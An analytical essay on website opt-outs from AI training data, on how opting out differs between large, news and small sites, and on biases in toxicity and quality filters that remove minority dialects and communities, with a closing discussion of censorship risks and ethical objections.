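Most opt-outs are a few lines in robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Owners who want to refuse training this way have to name each crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot. Common Crawl is a public web archive that many developers use. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

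A crawler that follows robots.txt can still collect a site's text from copies on other sites, because the file covers only the site it belongs to. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an EU study of a possible remedy, a registry of opt-outs combined with technology that recognises renamed or reformatted works.

Really Simple Licensing is the standard behind the clearing house that Reddit has backed. It adds a line to robots.txt that points crawlers to a file of licence terms, so an owner can ask for payment instead of only refusing access.

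A newer proposal, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, would replace the list of crawlers with a single ordinary robots.txt rule addressed to a purpose, such as AI training. Kelley works at Anthropic, and *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all announced plans in late October to support the idea. The proposal is still one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard. On November 1, Sasson (2026) noted in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that none of the three companies named in the title had begun to honour it. Under the draft, a general rule against all crawlers won't count as a training opt-out, so owners will have to add the new rule themselves.

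The rule may also cover different uses at different companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google the rule will stop Gemini from using the site's current pages to support its answers. An owner who wants to refuse training but still appear in those answers may hesitate to use the rule.

### Who opts out

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, is the best-known early count. It found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to three training collections, but on 3.4% of domains sampled at random from those collections.

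Newer counts show the same gap between large and small sites. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found that about 1.3% opted out of AI training. Sites on a list of the world's most popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country. The true rates are probably higher, because the lists of sites to crawl came from Common Crawl, so they miss many sites that block its crawler. In Slovakia, where it was possible to sample randomly from all registered domains, the rate was 4.3% in the random sample, compared with 2.9% in the Common Crawl list.

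In many cases the owner didn't make the decision to opt out. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs through a default setting, which it seems to have introduced in a single update in August or September. When a platform turned the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. Courts have not settled whether a default counts as the rights holder's decision.

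Among news sites, opting out varies most with reliability. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked which sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and used an independent organisation's ratings to measure the sites' reliability.

| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| One million most visited | 10.6% |
| One thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
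| Outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. But misinformation sites are less open than these files suggest, because some servers also refuse crawlers directly. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them.

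### Does the share of objectionable text rise?

If professional publishers opt out and anonymous forums don't, the share of objectionable text should rise without anyone choosing it. The news figures support the claim that publishers are opting out. Nobody appears to have counted opt-outs among anonymous forums, so it is a guess that they are staying. Opt-out counts for misinformation sites are a poor substitute, because a false article about vaccines can be polite.

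Evidence from the training data is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb, a large filtered collection of Common Crawl pages, and found that the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The comparison starts three years before OpenAI announced its crawler, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The share from hyperpartisan sites rose, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational also rose, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. By that measure, opt-outs have not lowered the quality of web text.

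Simple arithmetic also suggests a small effect. If toxic text makes up a share t of the web, and owners withdraw a share w of everything else, the new toxic share is

t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − w))

Suppose 1% of the text is toxic and all of it stays. If owners withdraw a quarter of the non-toxic text, the toxic share rises to 1.3%, and if they withdraw 45%, it rises to 1.8%. Owners would have to withdraw 91% of the non-toxic text to reach the 10% toxic share that worked best with steering in the 4chan experiment. Developers also filter and mix the text after collecting it, so they could easily reverse a small change.

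The kind of clean text lost when owners opt out may affect safety more than the proportion of toxic text in the data. Reputable newspapers report on hate crimes, fraud and abuse, and usually make clear what was wrong with them. Such reporting resembles the recontextualised text that helped models keep refusing harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. If models learn something similar from journalism, a newspaper's opt-out could make them less safe even though the amount of abusive text in the data stays the same. This is speculation, but researchers could test it.

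*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between two models that are identical except that one was trained without the opted-out text. Replacing the performance score with V_safe, the safety score after post-training, would measure how much respecting opt-outs reduces safety. The paper describes two ways to measure the gap. One leaves the text out of the whole training run, and the other adds it back near the end. The first seems better for measuring safety, since a text's effect can depend on when it appears in training.

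The result would also depend on how far back the developer applies the opt-outs. *Apertus* applied current crawler blocks to pages collected years earlier, which removed more text in English than in other languages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text that FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, had collected before 2024 came from domains that have since blocked Common Crawl from those pages, so a similar policy could remove about that much.

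### When one forum leaves, and when all of them do

Tests that remove one source at a time can miss the danger to safety when several owners opt out. In this invented example, five forums contain similar abusive text. A developer trains models on different numbers of these forums and gives them all the same safety training.

| Forums in the training data | Unsafe replies, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
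| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0 | 20 |

Unsafe replies stay at 5 if one forum opts out but rise to 20 if all five do. Each forum has a leave-one-out value of zero, so a developer who relied on those values would see no risk until most of the forums had opted out.

The same numbers determine who can bargain. Suppose the developer would pay up to $10,000 to avoid each extra unsafe reply in the table. A forum that threatens to leave on its own could demand nothing, but all five threatening to leave together could demand up to $150,000, or $30,000 each.

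Such a group would be hard to hold together. If four forums refused to sell, the fifth could still reduce unsafe replies from 20 to 9, so the developer would pay it up to $110,000. Every member would therefore be tempted to break away. Substitutes would weaken the group further. If synthetic text gave the developer the same benefit for $40,000, the five forums could not charge more than that in total.

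An individual right to leave can change very little, as Google's search setting shows. Liu followed 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and were therefore the most likely to use the setting. A week after it opened to everyone, Google's AI answers still cited more than 99.5% of them, and a second dataset showed no sign of departures by mid-November. Liu suggests that a site that leaves loses visibility and some clicks, and that a competitor takes its place. Training sends few or no visitors back to a site, so an owner loses much less by refusing it. That explains why more sites refuse training, but refusing gives an owner no bargaining power if the developer can do without the text.

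Liu concludes that publishers who want payment may gain more from rules on payment or from collective bargaining than from a right to opt out. However, competitors who jointly refuse to sell can break competition rules. Belgium has created a supervised negotiation procedure for press publishers. Advocate General Szpunar accepts such a procedure in principle, as long as either side can walk away without a contract (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). The Belgian procedure covers the online use of press articles, so an anonymous forum would need a different arrangement.

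Sites can also opt out together without any negotiation. Shoptet's update had roughly this effect, though losing text from online shops probably matters little for safety. If a company that hosts thousands of forums made the same change, it could move a developer from the top row of the table to the bottom one in a few weeks.

### Could safety value justify access anyway?

If withdrawing five forums really quadrupled a model's unsafe replies, it could harm the model's users and their potential victims, who have no part in the decision to opt out. One could argue that the public interest should then outweigh the owners' refusal. EU law already limits such refusals to support another public purpose, scientific research. Article 3 of the copyright directive lets research organisations mine text for this purpose if they have lawful access to it, and owners cannot opt out.

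The first objection is that a text's usefulness doesn't remove the need for its owner's consent. A text's value to someone else is normally a reason to ask for it, and perhaps to pay more, but not to take it. Copyright has many exceptions, so this objection isn't decisive, but it puts the burden on the developer to show a serious need that it can't meet in another way.

Developers are a long way from showing that safety requires text from forums that refuse. The evidence of a safety benefit is still thin, and nobody has shown that the available substitutes would work less well. A right to use that text without consent could also distort the measurements, because developers seeking access would gain from a high measured benefit.

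Abusive posts also raise a privacy problem because they often name their targets and may include home addresses, photographs or claims about someone's health or sexuality. The targets didn't write the posts and can't edit the forum's robots.txt file, so neither the owner's consent nor a copyright exception would settle their privacy claims. EU data protection law applies separately and gives extra protection to information about health, religion and sexual life. Developers could remove names and addresses before training, but some posts would still identify their targets, and nobody has tested whether the cleaned text would be as useful for safety.

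For now, these objections outweigh the case for commercial access. Research access is easier to defend. Under Article 3, a university could remove personal details from opted-out forums, compare models trained with and without that text, and publish only the results. If the safety gap were large and no substitute could close it, lawmakers would have to weigh safety against the interests that opt-outs protect.

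## What is lost when filters remove whole communities?

Developers filter out text without asking its writers, most of whom never find out, whereas an opt-out is a choice made by someone with a stake in the text. Sometimes a developer drops a forum because many of its posts are abusive, and can defend that as a choice. In other cases, a filter misclassifies a minority's ordinary speech as abuse or bad writing. That is an error, and it may make a model worse for the people whom toxicity filters should protect.

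### Site lists and word lists

The bluntest filters use only the web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web collection whose builders started with a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a corpus that relies on a list schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries and includes several social networks because their users may post adult material. Such a list can remove a support group along with the pornography on the same site.

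Word lists check a document's text, but they still remove harmless documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without its obscenity blocklist, which came from a search engine's autocomplete feature. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents and about a fifth of the tokens. The researchers grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. In small hand-checked samples, 22% of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

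The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many African Americans speak, and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers. It removed 6.2% of documents in English associated with white speakers.

These dialect figures are less reliable than they appear. Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model trained on tweets and census data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers check C4 documents that the same model had classed as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The word list may therefore have removed a lot of music spam along with people's speech, and nobody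 knows what share of the speech it removed.

### How ordinary speech gets labelled as toxic

Toxicity classifiers learn the mistakes of the people who label their training examples. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two widely used sets of labelled tweets. In one, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on these labels marked 46.3% of the African American English tweets that labellers had not called offensive as offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five datasets they examined.

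Perspective, which scored the 4chan models, also gave high toxicity scores to some harmless sentences in African American English. Sap and colleagues report that it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in that dialect, at 95%. A correction that taught a model to avoid the dialect could therefore make the model look safer on Perspective's scores.

Part of the bias comes from what labellers know and believe. When Sap and colleagues told labellers a tweet's likely dialect, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) suggests that labellers who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The labellers' race made no difference to how they rated these posts.

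Biased labels can also distort a model when they are used to detoxify it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods that relied on the same labelled comments to a version of GPT-2. One method, a form of steering, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method, the damage grew with the strength of the correction, and perplexity on African American English rose from about three times the level for white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

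Li and colleagues measured the side effects of steering by the model's average error on ordinary web text. Minority dialects are rare in that text, so the average would hardly change even if the model became much worse at handling them. A corrected model could therefore pass this test and be nearly useless to some of its users.

### Whose writing counts as good?

Quality filters have milder biases. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in a wealthy and educated area. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices went with an average score one percentage point higher, and all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

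Such preferences are harder to defend because the filter's scores tracked quality poorly. It gave similar scores to news from reliable and unreliable outlets, and its scores for English exam essays were much more closely related to the exam question than to the examiner's mark.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who ran each site and where, then applied ten quality and language filters. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though the test covered only pages that another tool had already identified as English. Some of these pages mixed languages, and others contained names that the filter did not treat as English.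 Topic explained only part of the gap.

### Have filters improved?

Recent audits have found mixed results. Stranisci and colleagues compared the old C4 word list with the toxicity classifier from Dolma, a newer open corpus. The table shows the share of sentences mentioning each group that each filter flagged.

| Sentences that mention | C4 word list | Dolma classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% |
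| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% |
| People questioning their gender | 62.3% | 50.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% |

The classifier has almost none of the word list's bias against sentences about transgender people and women, though it does badly on sentences about people who are questioning their gender. The percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. The figure of 99.3% therefore means that the word list flagged nearly all the sentences mentioning Central America that any filter flagged, not that it removes almost every mention of the region.

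Two students also read 500 of the audited sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the error rate in a normal corpus could be much lower.

Filters' treatment of dialect seems to have improved less. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 of them favoured white mainstream English over African American English. But the test documents were selected using the same unreliable dialect model, at probabilities of 80% or more, so some filters may have been right to mark them down. Eleven of the 16 filters also favoured real transcripts of conversation over song lyrics and tweets. Few such transcripts exist online, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

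The newest audit, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), tested five open moderation systems, which developers could also use to filter training text. The test cases covered 11 languages and used similar wording that is hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. In 51 of the 55 pairings of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between languages grew. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety tools, which gives them an interest in finding fault with existing ones, but the tests are public and others can rerun them.

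### Valuing text for one community at a time

A filter audit shows what is missing from a corpus, but not what difference the missing text would have made. Data valuation could help with this if the safety test measured whether the model recognises abuse aimed at members of a particular community and whether it responds well when they write to it in their own way.

Posts from a hostile forum might teach a model the coded insults used against a group, while the group's own forum shows how its members joke, argue and use reclaimed slurs. The model probably needs both to tell an attack from a friendly exchange, but nobody has tested this. The toxicity scores for the 4chan models combine 13 target groups, so we can't tell from them which groups benefited.

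An average score usually wouldn't show the effect. Suppose a community's members write 1% of the test prompts, and removing their forum cuts the share of good replies they receive from 90% to 60%. If everyone else's share rises from 90% to 90.4%, the average still goes up slightly, so a developer who looked only at the average would remove the forum.

Scores for each group solve this without extra training runs, because the developer only has to test the existing models on more prompts. Shapley values are additive, so a source's value for the average score is the weighted sum of its values for the groups.

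A general test with 1,000 prompts would contain only ten from this community. If three quarters of the replies to those ten were good, the score would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 470 prompts from the community. Comparing many groups also produces gaps by chance. If 11 groups were served equally well and each score had a standard error of two points, the best and worst scores would still differ by about six points on average. Sabadin and colleagues warn that the raw gap therefore exaggerates inequality.

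The test also has to count both false alarms and misses. A system that handles a language poorly may flag almost nothing in it, and so produce few false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can therefore look the most fairly treated if the developer counts only false alarms.

Even a careful group score depends on someone deciding what the group wants. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote in mainstream English. A model may therefore serve these users well by understanding the dialect but annoy them by imitating it. The text being scored may also come from outside the group. Of the filtered C4 texts that showed features of the dialect, the native speakers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. A high or low value for "African American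 text" might therefore be a poor measure of the value of what African Americans write.

### Exclude, cap, label, rewrite or ask

Excluding text from training data has improved safety most when the target is dangerous knowledge, and much less when it is abusive conduct. How much exclusion reduces representation depends on how developers choose what to remove. Dropping a forum devoted to abuse removes few voices that anyone would miss, but dropping every page that contains a word on a blocklist also removes sex education and legal debates.

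Limiting the amount of toxic text fits the 4chan results, but it doesn't correct a filter's mistakes. If a developer kept a random tenth of the text that the classifier in Sap and colleagues' test flags as offensive, the corpus would still lose more harmless text from some groups than others. It would keep about 58% of the African American English tweets that labellers had not called offensive, compared with 92% of such tweets in white-aligned English. A cap therefore works for sources that people have checked, but not for everything a classifier flags.

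Labelling keeps all the text, and the harm tags that Maini and colleagues inserted during pretraining made their model considerably safer. But wrongly labelling a community's text could be worse for that community than deleting the text. A model that isn't trained on a dialect will just be bad at it. If harmless posts in the dialect are repeatedly tagged as harmful, the model learns to associate the dialect with harm, and a search procedure that avoids the tag will also avoid the dialect. Xu and colleagues saw much the same effect with their biased labels.

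Rewriting helped models keep refusing harmful requests, and it suits outsiders' accounts of terrible events, but it can lose facts. In the part of the lynching-postcard dialogue that Maini and colleagues print, the parent leaves out the place and gives the date only as "a long time ago". Rewriting is a poor choice for a community's own speech because it replaces the speakers' words with a language model's. The students in Stranisci and colleagues' audit often wanted to keep a sentence because it was first-person testimony or represented a group, and a polite paraphrase would serve neither purpose.

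Asking the community is the only policy that deals with representation directly. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting affected groups about how the corpus represents them, and giving communities more control over how their data is collected and who owns it. Members could check samples of removed text, correct labels, and say which forums they would rather keep private. The safety benefit is untested, and members won't always agree. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study largely agreed on whether a text came from a native speaker, but hardly at all on whether a model should write such text or whether the text reinforced a stereotype.

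This evidence supports different defaults for the two kinds of exclusion. A community's ordinary speech should stay in the corpus unless its members object, and developers should check their filters against samples that members have read. A forum that exists mainly for abuse should stay out, because its safety value is still uncertain and substitutes may provide the same benefit. A developer who wants to test that value only needs to add a limited amount of the forum's text to a research model's training data.

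### How a censor could use the same tools

Any method for removing unwanted text will work on whatever its user doesn't want. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that this is already happening, citing reports that Chinese AI companies filter "problematic" information out of training data and compile keywords that conflict with official values. Filtering before pretraining is expensive, but it is more thorough than later controls because a model can't easily repeat what it never learned. Western models have also shown signs of self-censorship when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because state control has shaped the text available in that language.

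Data valuation could make such filtering more precise. By changing the test prompts, someone could turn an influence score for toxic replies into one for criticism of a government. They could then remove the few sources that contribute most to that criticism and leave a model that otherwise seems normal. Current scores may be too unreliable for this, but any improvement that helps a safety team would also help a censor.

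Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because unsafe models also hurt people. They recommend outside audits, standard tests for suppressed information and competition between models. They also consider the objection that they exaggerate the danger, since a government can simply ban a model it dislikes, and courts in liberal democracies can restrain some abuses. That is true, but people can't see that a source is missing the way they can see a ban.

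The argument that filtering is censorship can be taken too far. Removing a forum that organises harassment differs from hiding a massacre, and Stranisci and colleagues worry that opponents of hate speech laws will misuse their findings. Disclosure is probably the best safeguard. Maini and colleagues propose publishing a safety report card with each dataset, showing how much harmful text of each type the dataset contains. A useful card would also list the sources removed, the reasons, and how often each filter flags text about different groups.

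### Objections that no score answers

Some people would object to training on an abusive forum even if reliable measurements showed that it made a model much safer. One objection is that the posts degrade real people, and a company that trains on them uses that degradation as raw material. Another is that the company would earn money from a product improved by abuse, even if it never paid the abusers. Evidence of good results doesn't answer either objection, because both are about what is acceptable for a developer to do to people.

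But the same people might benefit most if the posts are used. If a model learned from the posts to recognise threats against a group, refusing to use them could leave the group less protected. This is a serious argument, but the group should decide whether to accept it, not a developer that wants the safer product.

Privacy also limits the case for inclusion, even for harmless text. Lucy and colleagues point out that some writers would prefer to stay out of training data, so removing their text isn't always a loss. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from African American communities without their consent could put their privacy at greater risk. Gururangan and colleagues faced a similar problem because their articles came from school pupils who had not agreed to the study. They used the articles only to test the filter, and did not train a model on them or release them.

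A developer could apply a similar restriction to abuse by training only a detector on it. HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited, was trained on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned. A detector doesn't write text for users, so it can't repeat the insults to them. But training on abuse doesn't guarantee a good filter. At its default setting, HateBERT flagged less than 1% of the audited sentences about each group. This arrangement also leaves the targets' names in the training data and still lets the developer profit. If the people attacked in the posts object for those reasons, the developer should leave the posts out, whatever their measured value.
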